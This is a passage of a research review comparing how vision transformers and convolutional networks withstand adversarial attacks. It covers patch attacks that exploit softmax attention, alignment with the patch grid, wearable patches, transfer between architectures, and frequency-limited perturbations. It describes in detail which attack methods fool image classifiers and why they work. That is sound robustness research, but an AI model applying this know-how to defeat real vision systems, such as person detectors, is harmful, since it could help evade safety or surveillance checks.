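
Spreading the altered pixels over more patches steadily strengthened the attack on ResNet-50, but against DeiT-S it stopped helping beyond 16 patches. With only 25 altered pixels, DeiT-S was more robust than ResNet-50 however the attacker arranged them. The larger transformer, DeiT-B, tolerated denser changes. When the attacker could change about 200 of the 256 pixels in one patch, DeiT-B kept 32.1% accuracy and ResNet-152 kept 25.1%.

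The second variant limits how much the attack can change each pixel value. With one patch and a limit of 8 grey levels, DeiT-S kept 66.8% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 51.2%. At 32 levels, DeiT-S was still more accurate, at 45.8% against 35.2%, but at 128 levels it fell to 14.5% and ResNet-50 to 24.6%. With four patches, ResNet-50 became the more accurate model between 16 and 32 levels.

Fu and colleagues conclude that the density and strength of the change within a patch determine which architecture is more robust. They used published models with different training recipes, so training may matter too. Gu and colleagues, whose models shared a recipe, found the transformers weaker even under faint patches, where each value could change by only 8 levels. One such patch fooled DeiT-S on 4.1% of images and ResNet-50 on 2.9%, and a faint 32×32 patch fooled them on 38.7% and 20.9%, respectively.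 DeiT-S's lead under faint patches in *Patch-Fool* may therefore come from its better training recipe, though the way the attack chose its patches could also contribute.

Adversarial training narrowed the gap between DeiT-Ti and ResNet-18 under a single patch. After Fu and colleagues trained both models against whole-image perturbations of up to 4/255, DeiT-Ti kept 22.5% accuracy under one patch and ResNet-18 kept 23.5%. Under two patches, ResNet-18 was still clearly ahead, with 11.6% to DeiT-Ti's 6.3%. Both models remained much weaker against patches than against whole-image perturbations.

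### A 30-point gap that depends on one ResNet

The largest reported advantage for ResNets comes from Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde (2021), in *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers*. Their attack ranks the patches of an image by the size of the loss gradient in each, then changes the pixels in the top patches along the gradient. They tested it on 300 ImageNet images using already published models, again without matching how the models were trained.

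| Model | Clean accuracy | One patch, any change | 256 scattered pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, 224-pixel images | 88.7% | 13.6% | 6.0% |
| DeiT | 85.7% | 17.3% | 4.7% |
| DeiT, distilled | 87.7% | 17.9% | 15.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 85.4% | 19.9% | 14.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 85.7% | 49.5% | 23.6% |
| Wide ResNet | 87.0% | 26.6% | 1.3% |
| MLP-Mixer | 83.7% | 26.9% | 6.0% |

The distilled DeiT learned partly from the outputs of another network. Joshi and colleagues put the advantage of ResNets at up to about 30 points, but only ResNet-101 leads by that much. ResNet-50 led the ordinary DeiT by 2.6 points, or eight images.

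Joshi and colleagues' attack may also have been too weak against some of the ResNets. It left ResNet-50 with 14.0% accuracy, while Fu and colleagues' attack, with a similar number of scattered pixels, left their ResNet-50 with 0.2%. The models and images differed, but much of the difference is probably because Joshi and colleagues' attack fixed its choice of pixels in advance, while Fu and colleagues' kept improving it during the attack. The 49.5% for ResNet-101 could be too high for the same reason. Joshi and colleagues found most transformers weaker than ResNet-50 against scattered pixels, but Fu and colleagues found the opposite with the stronger attack.

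The same models had closer accuracies when Joshi and colleagues also limited the strength of the change. With one patch, DeiT kept 72.4% accuracy and the two standard ResNets kept 67.4% and 69.1%. With five patches, the ResNets kept 31.2% and 32.9%, while no transformer kept more than 16.6%. The limit is unclear because the paper gives it as one grey level with the results but eight in the description of the models.

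### How one token can dominate

The usual explanation for these results is the softmax in the attention formula. A ViT with 224-pixel images has 197 tokens, including the class token. If a query gives all of them the same score, each gets 1/197 of the attention, or about 0.5%. If an attacker raises the score of one token by $s$, its share becomes

$$a(s) = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + 196}.$$

Raising the score by 2 gives the token 3.6% of the attention, raising it by 4 gives 22%, and raising it by 8 gives 94%. The other tokens then share the remaining 6%, so the altered patch adds its own content and reduces the contribution of the rest of the image.

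In a convolution, the filter weights stay fixed, so an altered patch cannot reduce the weight given to other parts of the image. The patch also affects distant positions only in the deeper layers.

Each token computes its own attention weights, so the attacker has to raise the patch's score for many queries at once. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) explain in *Give Me Your Attention* why one patch can do this. In the models they examined, the queries often lie close together and far from the keys, so moving one key towards the queries raises its score for nearly all of them. Large weights in the matrices that produce queries and keys make this easier, because they turn a small change in a token into a large change in its score. Training makes these weights much larger. The combined query and key matrix in the first layer could stretch a vector by a factor of at most 0.8 in a base-sized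 ViT with random weights, 61 in a trained ViT-B and 175 in a trained DeiT-B.

The softmax may also explain the transformer's better resistance to ordinary corruption such as blur. If blur lowers a token's score by 2, its share of the attention drops from 0.5% to 0.07%, so it contributes almost nothing. Gu and colleagues show examples in which DeiT attends less to corrupted patches that cover the main object, while the feature maps of a ResNet hardly change.

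Their measurements under attack show a weaker effect than the softmax example. They computed how strongly each pixel affected the score of the wrong class and added up the effects inside the adversarial patch. The patch accounted for 2.2% of the total in DeiT-S and 0.55% in ResNet-50, where an even spread would give 0.51%. The most influential pixel in the image lay inside the patch in 9.6% of cases for DeiT-S and 0.25% for ResNet-50. The patch clearly influences DeiT-S more than ResNet-50, but most of the gradient still falls outside it. Gradients are only an indirect measure of attention weights, so the patch could still dominate some attention heads.

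Gu and colleagues found that a single adversarial patch fooled DeiT-S, a vision transformer, on 61.5% of images, ResNet-50 on 30.6%, and MLP-Mixer on 31.4%. MLP-Mixer also splits the image into patches but has no attention, so the splitting alone is unlikely to explain DeiT-S's weakness. Swin, whose attention covers only local windows, was about as robust as the convolutional networks, and LeViT, which combines convolutions with self-attention, fell between them and DeiT-S. Attention across the whole image would explain this ordering, but the models also differ in size and other components.

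Experiments on DETR, a program that locates objects in an image with a convolutional network followed by a transformer, show more directly that misdirected attention can be enough to cause failure. Lovisotto and colleagues optimised a patch only to attract attention in the first transformer layer, not to cause wrong outputs. In one version of DETR, a patch covering less than 0.64% of the image lowered the average precision, a standard detection score, from 54.4 to 2.1. In another version the score fell only from 53.0 to 29.5, so the damage depends on the model.

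### Why ordinary gradients understate the weakness

A gradient attack can overlook this route. When all scores are equal, the slope of $a(s)$ is $a(1-a)$, or about 0.005. An attacker relying on that slope would expect raising the score by 8 to give the token about 4.5% of the attention, but it gives 94%. The slope is also close to zero when another token already holds nearly all the attention.

In a full self-attention layer, the output is the matrix of attention weights $A$ multiplied by the values, so the gradient has two parts:

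$$\nabla_X \big(A(X)\,X\,W_V\big) = \big[(\nabla_X A)\,X + A\,\mathbf{1}\big]\,W_V.$$

In this simplified notation, the first part describes how the perturbation changes the weights, and the second describes how it changes the values that the weights mix. Lovisotto and colleagues found that the first part was typically about a twentieth the size of the second in the ViTs and DeiTs they tested. PGD therefore behaves almost as if the attention weights were fixed, and mostly optimizes the damage that a patch does through its values.

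Their solution, Attention-Fool, adds a loss term based on the attention scores before the softmax, where the gradient does not shrink. This term raises the adversarial patch's score across all heads and layers, giving more weight to those that respond best. The version in the table targets the class token's query. Lovisotto and colleagues placed a 16×16-pixel patch in the top-left corner of 1,000 ImageNet images and ran 250 steps of PGD, with and without the momentum that MIM also uses. For the two models that take 384×384 images, the patch covers only 0.17% of the image.

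| Attack | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ViT-B, 384 pixels | DeiT-B | DeiT-B, 384 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | 85.0% | 86.4% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| PGD | 55.1% | 13.5% | 31.2% | 36.0% | 58.8% |
| PGD with attention term | n/a | 2.6% | 13.0% | 33.7% | 57.2% |
| PGD with momentum | 49.0% | 3.1% | 13.2% | 16.8% | 41.7% |
| Both | n/a | 0.1% | 1.9% | 13.1% | 40.6% |

The 384-pixel DeiT-B seemed more robust than the ResNet-50 under plain PGD, but it was less robust when each model faced the strongest attack against it. Momentum accounts for nearly all of that change, and the attention term for about one point. The attention term made a large difference only to the ViTs trained without DeiT's recipe. Attacks using ordinary gradients therefore underestimate how vulnerable ViTs are, but the size of the error varies with training, and part of it comes from a weak optimiser.

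Patch-Fool's attention term applies to the weights after the softmax, so it has the same small gradients. When Lovisotto and colleagues tested that term with the patch fixed in the corner, DeiT-B kept 52.9% accuracy, far more than it kept under the ordinary loss with momentum. They had replaced Patch-Fool's optimiser and its choice of patch, so they tested the loss, not the complete attack.

### The patch grid and the position of the patch

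Most of these attacks align the altered square with the ViT's grid, which could give the attacker an unfair advantage. Gu and colleagues therefore placed the square at random, where it usually overlaps four input patches and controls only part of each. The fooling rate for DeiT-S fell from 61.5% to 47.9%. The ResNet's fooling rate of 30.6% should change little, because a ResNet does not cut its input into 16-pixel patches. If so, alignment accounts for about 14 of the 31 points between the models, and DeiT-S is still clearly weaker than the ResNet without it.

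A square smaller than an input patch also gives the attacker only partial control of a token. When Lovisotto and colleagues shrank their square from 16×16 to 8×8 pixels, DeiT-B's accuracy under attack rose from 13.1% to 65.3%. Joshi and colleagues found that transformers were at least as robust as ResNets to squares smaller than a token.

Moving an adversarial patch after it has been computed gives further evidence that the grid matters. When Gu and colleagues shifted the patch by one pixel, it fooled DeiT-S on only 0.3% of images. When they shifted it by 16 pixels, so that it exactly covered the neighbouring input patch, it fooled DeiT-S on 8.4%. For DeiT-Ti the figures were 2.5% and 29.2%, while for both ResNets they stayed below 0.5%. The 16-pixel shift gives the ViT the same patch contents with a different position vector, whereas a one-pixel shift changes the contents of at least two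 input patches. The 8.4% is a small fraction of the 61.5% that the patch achieved in the position where they computed it, although Gu and colleagues describe the aligned patch as still highly effective. Alignment therefore preserves some of the patch's effect, while the rest depends on its original position.

The patch's position can also change the ranking. Gu and colleagues measured the fooling rate at every position of the grid. For ResNet-18 it ranged from 17% in two corners to 60% near the centre, while for DeiT-Ti it was similar everywhere. Objects in ImageNet photographs tend to be in the middle, but the ResNet was still weakest there when the researchers used only images with objects in the corners. They suggest that central pixels affect more of a ResNet's later outputs than border pixels do.

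A patch in the corner therefore makes a ResNet look more robust than it is. When Lovisotto and colleagues moved their patch to the centre, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 31.1%. DeiT-B was still far behind at 11.7%, but the 384-pixel DeiT-B now led with 42.3% under the most successful attack on it. The patch covered only a third as much of the image for that model, so the reversal is weak evidence about the architecture.

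### Smoothing the attention

If a single token can take too much of the attention, making the softmax less sensitive to large scores should help. Gu and colleagues divided all scores by a temperature $T$ greater than one:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(Z_{ij}/T)}{\sum_k \exp(Z_{ik}/T)},$$

where $Z_{ij}$ is the score that token $i$ gives to token $j$. In the example with 197 tokens, a temperature of 2 turns an advantage of 8 into one of 4, and the token's share drops from 94% to 22%.

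Gu and colleagues report that smoothing made DeiT and LeViT harder to fool at several temperatures and rarely lowered clean accuracy. It did little for Swin, which already limits how far one patch's influence spreads. These results support the view that attention contributes to the weakness, since smoothing changes only the attention.

Smoothed attention is less convincing as a defence. An attacker who can raise the score by 16 instead of 8 regains the full 94% at a temperature of 2. The test also used only the cross-entropy loss, so it does not show how well smoothed attention resists an attack on the attention scores, such as Attention-Fool.

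### Patches for many images and for the physical world

The attacks above compute a new patch for each image, and these patches rarely work on other images. Gu and colleagues found that a 16×16 patch made for one image fooled DeiT-S on only 2.1% of others. A printed patch has to work on images the attacker has not seen. Weaker or more general patches often fool transformers less than they fool convolutional networks. Bai and colleagues' texture patches fooled a ResNet more often than DeiT-S until the ResNet was trained with similar augmentation. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports that patches fooled ViT-B/16 on 0.71% of images and Swin-Tiny on 0.67%, compared with 58% for SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network. The transformer rates are so far below those of the white-box attacks that the patches probably exploited little of what makes a ViT vulnerable.

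Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, tried to make patches that could work on clothing. They fine-tuned four published ViT-B/16 models, which differed in their pre-training, to tell images of people from other images. While computing each patch, they rotated, resized and distorted it, varied the lighting and added artificial fabric creases. The table gives the share of images of people that each model then missed.

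| Pre-training of the ViT-B/16 | People missed |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k, with labels | 40.0% |
| ImageNet, with labels | 66.4% |
| DINOv3, self-supervised | 65.2% |
| DINO, self-supervised | 99.97% |

Cools and colleagues present this as evidence that patch attacks carry over from convolutional networks to ViTs. They carried over the method, adapting it from an attack on convolutional object detectors and optimising it separately for each ViT. They tested no convolutional classifier, so their results cannot show which architecture is more vulnerable, but they do show that a single architecture's vulnerability can vary widely with its training.

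The patches were also far larger than one token. Cools and colleagues resized them to between 30% and 60% of the image and placed them at random, so some may have hidden the person. They did not test patches of random noise, which they name as future work. The success rate includes people whom a model would have missed anyway. This matters for the DINOv3 model because, after its final training, it failed to recognise 31% of people in images without a patch.

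## Do attacks on one architecture fool the other?

If a perturbation computed on one model (the source) also fools another (the target), it must have changed something that both models respond to. Transfer between a ViT and a convolutional network is therefore evidence that they share some features, meaning image patterns that affect the class scores.

Linear classifiers show the connection. Suppose the source has weights $w$ and the attacker moves every input by $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. If every weight in both models has the absolute value $m$, the score of a target with weights $v$ changes by

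$$\varepsilon\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(w_i)\,v_i = \varepsilon\,m\,n\,(2p-1),$$

where $p$ is the share of the $n$ inputs for which the two models' weights have the same sign. In the earlier ImageNet example, the source's score moves by about 2.4. The target's score moves by about 0.5 if 60% of the signs agree, and stays the same if only half agree, as they would by chance.

Low transfer is harder to interpret because the models may respond to different features, or the attack may have overfitted to the source model and missed weaknesses that both models share. Transfer also depends on the target's robustness, since a fragile model can fail under a poorly matched perturbation that a more robust one withstands.

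### Low transfer in the first experiments

Mahmood and colleagues measured how well attacks transferred between every pair of their models, using 1,000 images per pair. They ran FGSM, PGD and MIM on the source model and reported the result of whichever attack fooled the target most often. The table gives their ImageNet results, with each pixel value changed by at most about sixteen grey levels. The BiT (Big Transfer) models are the ResNets with the same pre-training as the ViTs.

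| Source | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | BiT-R50 | BiT-R152x4 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | – | 89.1% | 40.8% | 27.4% | 44.0% | 40.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 90.9% | – | 40.0% | 26.9% | 43.7% | 40.8% |
| BiT-R50 | 9.8% | 8.4% | – | 24.9% | 24.7% | 18.7% |
| BiT-R152x4 | 8.2% | 7.6% | 28.0% | – | 15.1% | 12.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8% | 18.8% | 55.3% | 24.4% | – | 86.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.9% | 22.1% | 54.1% | 26.8% | 89.4% | – |

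The transfer rate was 87% to 91% between the two ViTs and between the two ordinary ResNets. It was 40% to 44% from a ViT to an ordinary ResNet and 19% to 26% in the other direction. Mahmood and colleagues concluded that perturbations do not readily transfer between the two architectures.

Transfer was also low between some models of the same architecture, so other differences can reduce it too. BiT and the ordinary ResNets are both convolutional, but perturbations computed on the BiT models fooled the ResNets on only 12% to 25% of images, less often than perturbations from the ViTs did. Perturbations from a version of ViT-L/16 that takes 512-pixel images fooled ViT-B/16 on 28.0% of images, compared with 90.9% for those from the 224-pixel version.

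On CIFAR-10, with pixel values changed by at most about eight levels, adversarial images crafted against ViT-L/16 fooled BiT-R50 42.5% of the time and ResNet-56 13.0% of the time. The shared pre-training of the ViT and BiT may explain the higher figure, but images crafted against BiT-R50 fooled ViT-L/16 only 5.7% of the time.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues found even less transfer with a much smaller budget of one grey level. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each target lost on images made by attacking the other model in the pair with PGD.

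| Pair | ViT to ResNet, ImageNet only | ViT to ResNet, JFT-300M | ResNet to ViT, ImageNet only | ResNet to ViT, JFT-300M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ResNet-101x1 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| ViT-B/32, ResNet-50x3 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| ViT-L/16, ResNet-101x3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| ViT-L/32, ResNet-152x4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The same perturbations reduced the source models to between 2% and 20% accuracy. Bhojanapalli and colleagues did not test transfer between ViTs or between ResNets, so their figures cannot show whether the attacks transferred poorly because the architectures differed. A change of one grey level may be too small to transfer to any other model.

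Two of their observations suggest overfitting. The perturbations computed on ViTs visibly followed the patch boundaries, which play no role in a ResNet. And among the models pre-trained on JFT-300M, perturbations from ResNets lowered the ViTs' accuracy by 0.8 to 1.2 points under FGSM but only 0.2 to 0.6 under PGD, even though PGD did far more damage to the ResNets themselves. These differences amount to a few images in 1,000, but FGSM had the larger effect on the ViT in all four pairs.

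### Attacking both architectures at once

Because attacks on one architecture often fail on the other, one proposed defence keeps a ViT and a BiT model and picks one at random to classify each image. On ImageNet, the best attack on the 512-pixel ViT-L/16 always fooled that model but fooled BiT-R152x4 only 26.3% of the time. Against a random choice between the two, the attack would succeed on about 63% of images.

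A white-box attacker can do better by attacking both models together. Mahmood and colleagues' attack adds the two models' gradients at every step, each multiplied by a chosen weight, and emphasises the parts of the image where the ViT's attention is highest. It succeeded on 74.0% of CIFAR-10 images, 84.4% of CIFAR-100 images and 91.8% of ImageNet images. Pairing the architectures is therefore not a reliable defence against an attacker who knows both models.

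The combined attack could succeed even if the models shared no features. A budget of sixteen grey levels is large enough for two unrelated perturbations, because ordinary models fail at two or three levels. In the linear example, an attacker could use half of the inputs against each model and move both scores by half the maximum.

The pair did help against black-box attackers. Under RayS, an attack that repeatedly queries the defence and adjusts the image, robust accuracy increased by 66.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 32.1 points on ImageNet. Some of this gain may come from the random choice of model, which makes the pair's answers inconsistent. Another attacker had all the CIFAR-10 training images and trained a substitute model on the pair's answers. The pair kept 57% accuracy under that attack, 26.2 points more than a single model.

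### The same models under a better attack

One way to test for overfitting is to change only the attack and keep the models, images and budget the same. Ma, Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks*, with 5,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 16/255. Their attack, MIG, uses momentum like MIM but replaces the ordinary gradient with an integrated gradient, which it computes by darkening the image to 20 levels of brightness, averaging the gradients across them and multiplying each pixel's average by the pixel's value.

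The table gives the average success rate on three convolutional networks and five transformers, none of which served as a source.

| Source | Attack | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B | FGSM | 33.5% | 37.3% |
| DeiT-B | PGD | 25.8% | 49.3% |
| DeiT-B | MIM | 51.1% | 68.0% |
| DeiT-B | MIG | 81.2% | 89.9% |
| Inception-v4 (convolutional) | FGSM | 34.6% | 19.7% |
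| Inception-v4 | PGD | 22.5% | 12.3% |
| Inception-v4 | MIM | 48.9% | 26.9% |
| Inception-v4 | MIG | 87.1% | 63.0% |

PGD transferred poorly even from one convolutional network to others, so its low transfer to ViTs is weak evidence about the effect of architecture. FGSM, which is much weaker against the source, transferred better than PGD in three of the four comparisons. With MIG, transfer between the architectures more than tripled in both directions. Most of the low transfer under PGD was therefore due to the attack. The PGD figures may be slightly too high, because Ma and colleagues made sure that the source models classified the original images correctly but did not do the same for the target models.

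Ma and colleagues credit MIG's success partly to implementation invariance, which means that two networks that give the same output for every input also have the same integrated gradients. Ordinary gradients have this property too, so it cannot explain why MIG does better than attacks that use them. MIG more plausibly succeeds because averaging over several versions of an image removes details that matter only to the source model.

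Using both a convolutional network and a transformer as sources also helped. When Ma and colleagues ran MIG on VGG-19 and DeiT-S together, it fooled the convolutional targets on 90.1% of images and four transformers on 92.2%. Two papers from 2026 also report better transfer from convolutional networks to ViTs by changing the attack. *Latent Transfer Attack* computes perturbations in the compressed image space of a generative model, which favours smooth changes. *Season* separates the coarse and fine parts of each update so that they do not interfere with each other.

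### Attacks on a ViT's internal features

Some newer attacks try to disrupt a ViT's internal features instead of its final answer. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced dSVA, which trains a separate generator network to produce perturbations. Once trained, the generator needs only one pass to attack a new image.

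The generator learns from two self-supervised ViTs, DINO and MAE (which learns to reconstruct hidden patches of an image). It is trained to alter each image so that its features differ as much as possible from those of the original. It targets the keys in DINO's tenth layer and the queries in MAE's tenth layer, with more weight on patches that receive more attention from the class token.

Wu and colleagues tested dSVA on 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of ten grey levels. The table gives average fooling rates on six convolutional networks and five transformers, and the rate on MLP-Mixer. ATT is an attack designed for ViTs, and CDA is an older attack that, like dSVA, trains a generator.

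| Attack | Source | Convolutional networks | Transformers | MLP-Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | ViT-B/16 | 43.1% | 42.9% | 65.2% |
| ATT | ViT-B/16 | 51.7% | 53.0% | 82.5% |
| CDA | DenseNet-169 (convolutional) | 85.9% | 41.0% | 52.0% |
| CDA | ViT-B/16 | 84.7% | 63.6% | 80.6% |
| dSVA | DINO and MAE | 91.7% | 63.6% | 85.4% |

Although both of its source models are ViTs, dSVA fooled the convolutional networks more often than the transformers, with rates of 82% to 97% on individual convolutional networks and 41% to 85% on individual transformers. Wu and colleagues attribute its strength to self-supervised features, but CDA with an ordinary ViT-B/16 fooled the transformers just as often on average. dSVA's advantage over CDA was limited to the convolutional networks and MLP-Mixer.

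Wu and colleagues also argue that DINO captures shape and MAE captures texture, so an attack on both disrupts more of what other models use. With DINO alone, dSVA fooled the convolutional networks on 78.8% of images and the transformers on 45.9%. With MAE alone, the figures were 83.4% and 48.1%. Combining the two was clearly better, but Ma and colleagues also gained from using two sources without choosing them for shape and texture, so the gain is weak evidence about which features the targets share.

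A targeted attack gives stronger evidence of shared features because it must produce one particular wrong class out of 1,000. In *AMGAA*, Ou, Lu and colleagues (2026) combined the ViT-B/16 features of the original image with those of an image from the target class, giving more weight to patches with high attention. A generator then turned the result into a perturbation focused on the 16 patches with the highest attention. The table gives targeted success rates on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 16/255, averaged over 20 target classes.

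| Target | PGD | AMGAA |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (the source) | 96.1% | 91.4% |
| Swin-B | 29.6% | 55.4% |
| RVT (a transformer designed for robustness) | 12.4% | 40.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 11.4% | 30.1% |
| VGG-19 | 9.9% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 5.6% | 14.1% |

Ou and colleagues report an average success rate of 43.2%, which falls to 33.6% when the source model is excluded and only the other five are counted. AMGAA roughly tripled PGD's success on the convolutional networks but was still less successful on them than on the transformers. The comparison may overstate AMGAA's advantage, because adding momentum made Ou and colleagues' baseline attack transfer worse, whereas Ma and colleagues found that it improved transfer.

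Success rates of 14% to 30% on the convolutional networks are still far above chance. Merely degrading the image could cause many wrong answers, but it would seldom produce the one the attacker wanted. Convolutional networks must therefore associate at least some of the same patterns with a class as ViT-B/16 does.

### Different features or an overfitted attack?

Even with better attacks, perturbations made on convolutional networks transfer less well to transformers than those made on other transformers. On Ma and colleagues' five transformer targets, the MIG attack succeeded with 89.9% of images made on DeiT-B, a transformer, and 63.0% of those made on Inception-v4, a convolutional network. Both sources were tested on the same targets, so differences in how hard the targets are to fool can't explain the 27-point gap. On the convolutional targets, Inception-v4 led by only six points.

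CDA gives almost the same pattern in Wu and colleagues' experiments. Replacing DenseNet-169 with ViT-B/16 as the source raised the fooling rate on transformers by almost 23 points and lowered it on convolutional networks by about one. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) likewise reports much lower transfer from Inception-v3 to ViT-B/16 than in the opposite direction.

These comparisons suggest that transformers respond less to some of the patterns that attacks on convolutional networks exploit, but they don't identify those patterns. The patch grid, which most of the transformer targets share with DeiT-B, may explain some of the difference. But attacks made on DeiT-B also led those made on Inception-v4 by 20 points on Swin, which uses smaller patches, so the grid probably isn't the whole explanation. The small differences on convolutional targets are less informative, because those networks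 may be so fragile at these budgets that most structured perturbations fool them.

Training also affects which perturbations transfer. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, ran MIG with a budget of sixteen levels on three convolutional networks and a small ViT, then tested the resulting images on seven larger convolutional networks and ViT-B/16. They used an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of every model. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so a lower figure means more transfer.

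| Source training | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarial | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Attacks made on adversarially trained models transferred better, including from convolutional networks to ViTs and the other way round. Awad and colleagues think this is because adversarial training makes models rely on parts of objects instead of fine texture, and therefore on similar features. Their evidence, a visual comparison of integrated gradients, is only suggestive. Adversarial training might also make the source model's gradients smoother and the attack less prone to overfitting. But that alone would not explain why the improvement was much larger on adversarially trained targets, where accuracy fell by 35 points, than on ordinary ones, where it fell by six.

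When both source and target were adversarially trained, target accuracy averaged 9.0% for attacks between convolutional networks and 12.0% for attacks between the two ViTs. Given the overall average of 13.2%, these figures imply about 22% for pairs with different architectures. Switching to a source with only ordinary training therefore raised an adversarially trained target's accuracy more than switching to a source with a different architecture.

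## Attacks limited to certain spatial frequencies

Attacks made on convolutional networks transfer better to other convolutional networks than to transformers, so some of the patterns these attacks exploit probably matter less to transformers. Shao and colleagues proposed that high spatial frequencies, or fine detail, explain this difference. Several groups have examined this by limiting perturbations, or the images themselves, to part of the frequency range.

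### Magnitude, phase and edges

The Fourier transform splits an image into waves of different frequencies. For an image $x$ of $M \times N$ pixels, it computes a complex number for every pair of frequencies $u$ and $v$:

$$F(u,v) = \sum_{m,n} x(m,n)\,e^{-2\pi i\left(\frac{um}{M}+\frac{vn}{N}\right)} = |F(u,v)|\,e^{i\phi(u,v)}.$$

The magnitude $|F(u,v)|$ is the strength of the wave, and the phase $\phi(u,v)$ determines where its crests lie. If the whole image shifts sideways by $d$ pixels, and the pixels that leave one side return on the other, every magnitude stays the same and each phase changes by $2\pi v d/N$. The phases therefore carry the information about position.

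To filter a perturbation, researchers transform it into spatial frequencies, set the unwanted ones to zero and convert the result back into pixels. A low-pass filter keeps the low frequencies and a high-pass filter keeps the high ones.

A row of pixels that alternates between wide dark and bright bars shows why a sharp edge needs both low and high frequencies. Its brightness follows the pattern

$$\sin t + \tfrac{1}{3}\sin 3t + \tfrac{1}{5}\sin 5t + \dots$$

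All these waves cross zero together at the edges of the bars. The lowest-frequency wave has 81% of the energy, and the higher-frequency ones make the edges sharp. With the same magnitudes but random phases, the waves would no longer line up and the edges would disappear. A low-pass filter blurs an edge but leaves it in place. A perturbation can therefore follow a contour while consisting mainly of low frequencies.

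Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, a thesis on how strongly small input changes can affect a network's output, found that the energy of natural images falls steeply as frequency rises, while the energy of random noise is the same at all frequencies. Several adversarial attacks also produced perturbations that were weak relative to the image at low frequencies and much stronger relative to it at high ones. A classifier that depends on fine, high-frequency detail should therefore be easier to fool.

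### Filtering a finished perturbation

Shao and colleagues ran 40 steps of PGD as usual and then filtered the resulting perturbation using the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that needs only real numbers. Their low band contains 32×32 of the 224×224 components, or 2%, and their high band contains 192×192, or 73%. The remaining quarter is in neither band and, judging by the sizes, consists of waves that vary quickly in one direction and slowly in the other, such as fine vertical stripes.

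The table gives accuracy under attack with a budget of 0.01, or about 2.6 grey levels. Without a filter, the same attack reduced the accuracy of each of these models to 2% or less.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Low band only | High band only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 55.8% | 33.4% |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.2% | 50.2% | 47.5% |
| ViT-B/16 after a ResNet | 84.0% | 79.0% | 7.3% |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 80.1% | 75.8% | 3.1% |
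| MLP-Mixer | 73.8% | 60.0% | 6.7% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7% | 76.4% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-50 variant | 77.6% | 59.0% | 3.3% |

The high-frequency part of the perturbation did far more damage to the ResNet than to the plain ViTs, while the low-frequency part did slightly more damage to the ViTs. The pattern was the same at a tenth of this budget, where ViT-B/16 kept 66.3% accuracy under high-frequency perturbations and 71.9% under low-frequency ones, compared with 47.7% and 75.0% for the ResNet. The high band did more damage even to ViT-B/16, but it also has 36 times as many components as the low band.

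Self-attention alone does not make a model resistant to high-frequency attacks. T2T-ViT repeatedly merges neighbouring tokens before its main transformer layers, and it was as sensitive to these attacks as the ResNet. MLP-Mixer, which uses neither attention nor ordinary convolutional layers, was nearly as sensitive. The most informative comparison is between ViT-B/16 and a version that takes its input from a ResNet, which had the same pre-training data. The added convolutional layers lowered accuracy under high-frequency attacks from 33.4% to 7.3% and raised it under low-frequency attacks from 55.8% to 79.0%. Early local processing therefore seems to matter more than whether the later layers use self-attention.

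Shao and colleagues suggest that these early layers learn edges and lines, which they count as high-frequency patterns. In their feature maps, such patterns are clear in the first block of two ResNets and hard to find in ViT-B/16. But to make the maps equal in size, they enlarged the ViT's input to 1,792 pixels, eight times its normal width. This spreads every edge over eight times as many pixels, so the maps are weak evidence about how the ViT processes edges at normal size.

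Filtering after the attack is also limited because PGD optimised the perturbation as a whole, so the low-frequency remainder may be much weaker than the best low-frequency perturbation. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) instead returned the perturbation to a chosen frequency band after every PGD step when attacking vision-language models, which answer questions about images. With a budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded on 79% of samples when restricted to the low band and 82% when restricted to the high band. The experiment did not compare architectures, but it shows that an attack designed for low frequencies can be about as effective as one designed for high frequencies.

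### Filtering the image

In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021) removed frequencies from clean images instead of from perturbations. When they removed high frequencies, ResNets lost accuracy more sharply than ViTs. A ResNet-50 with extra pre-training was more accurate than ViT-L/16 when the filter kept a wide band, but less accurate when it kept a narrow one. When they removed low frequencies, the ViTs' accuracy fell most steeply. MLP-Mixer behaved more like the ResNets, as it had in Shao and colleagues' experiment.

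This result supports the same view and does not depend on the choice of attack. However, it concerns what the models need to recognise an unaltered image. A model could recognise images without their fine detail and still be easy to fool by changing that detail.

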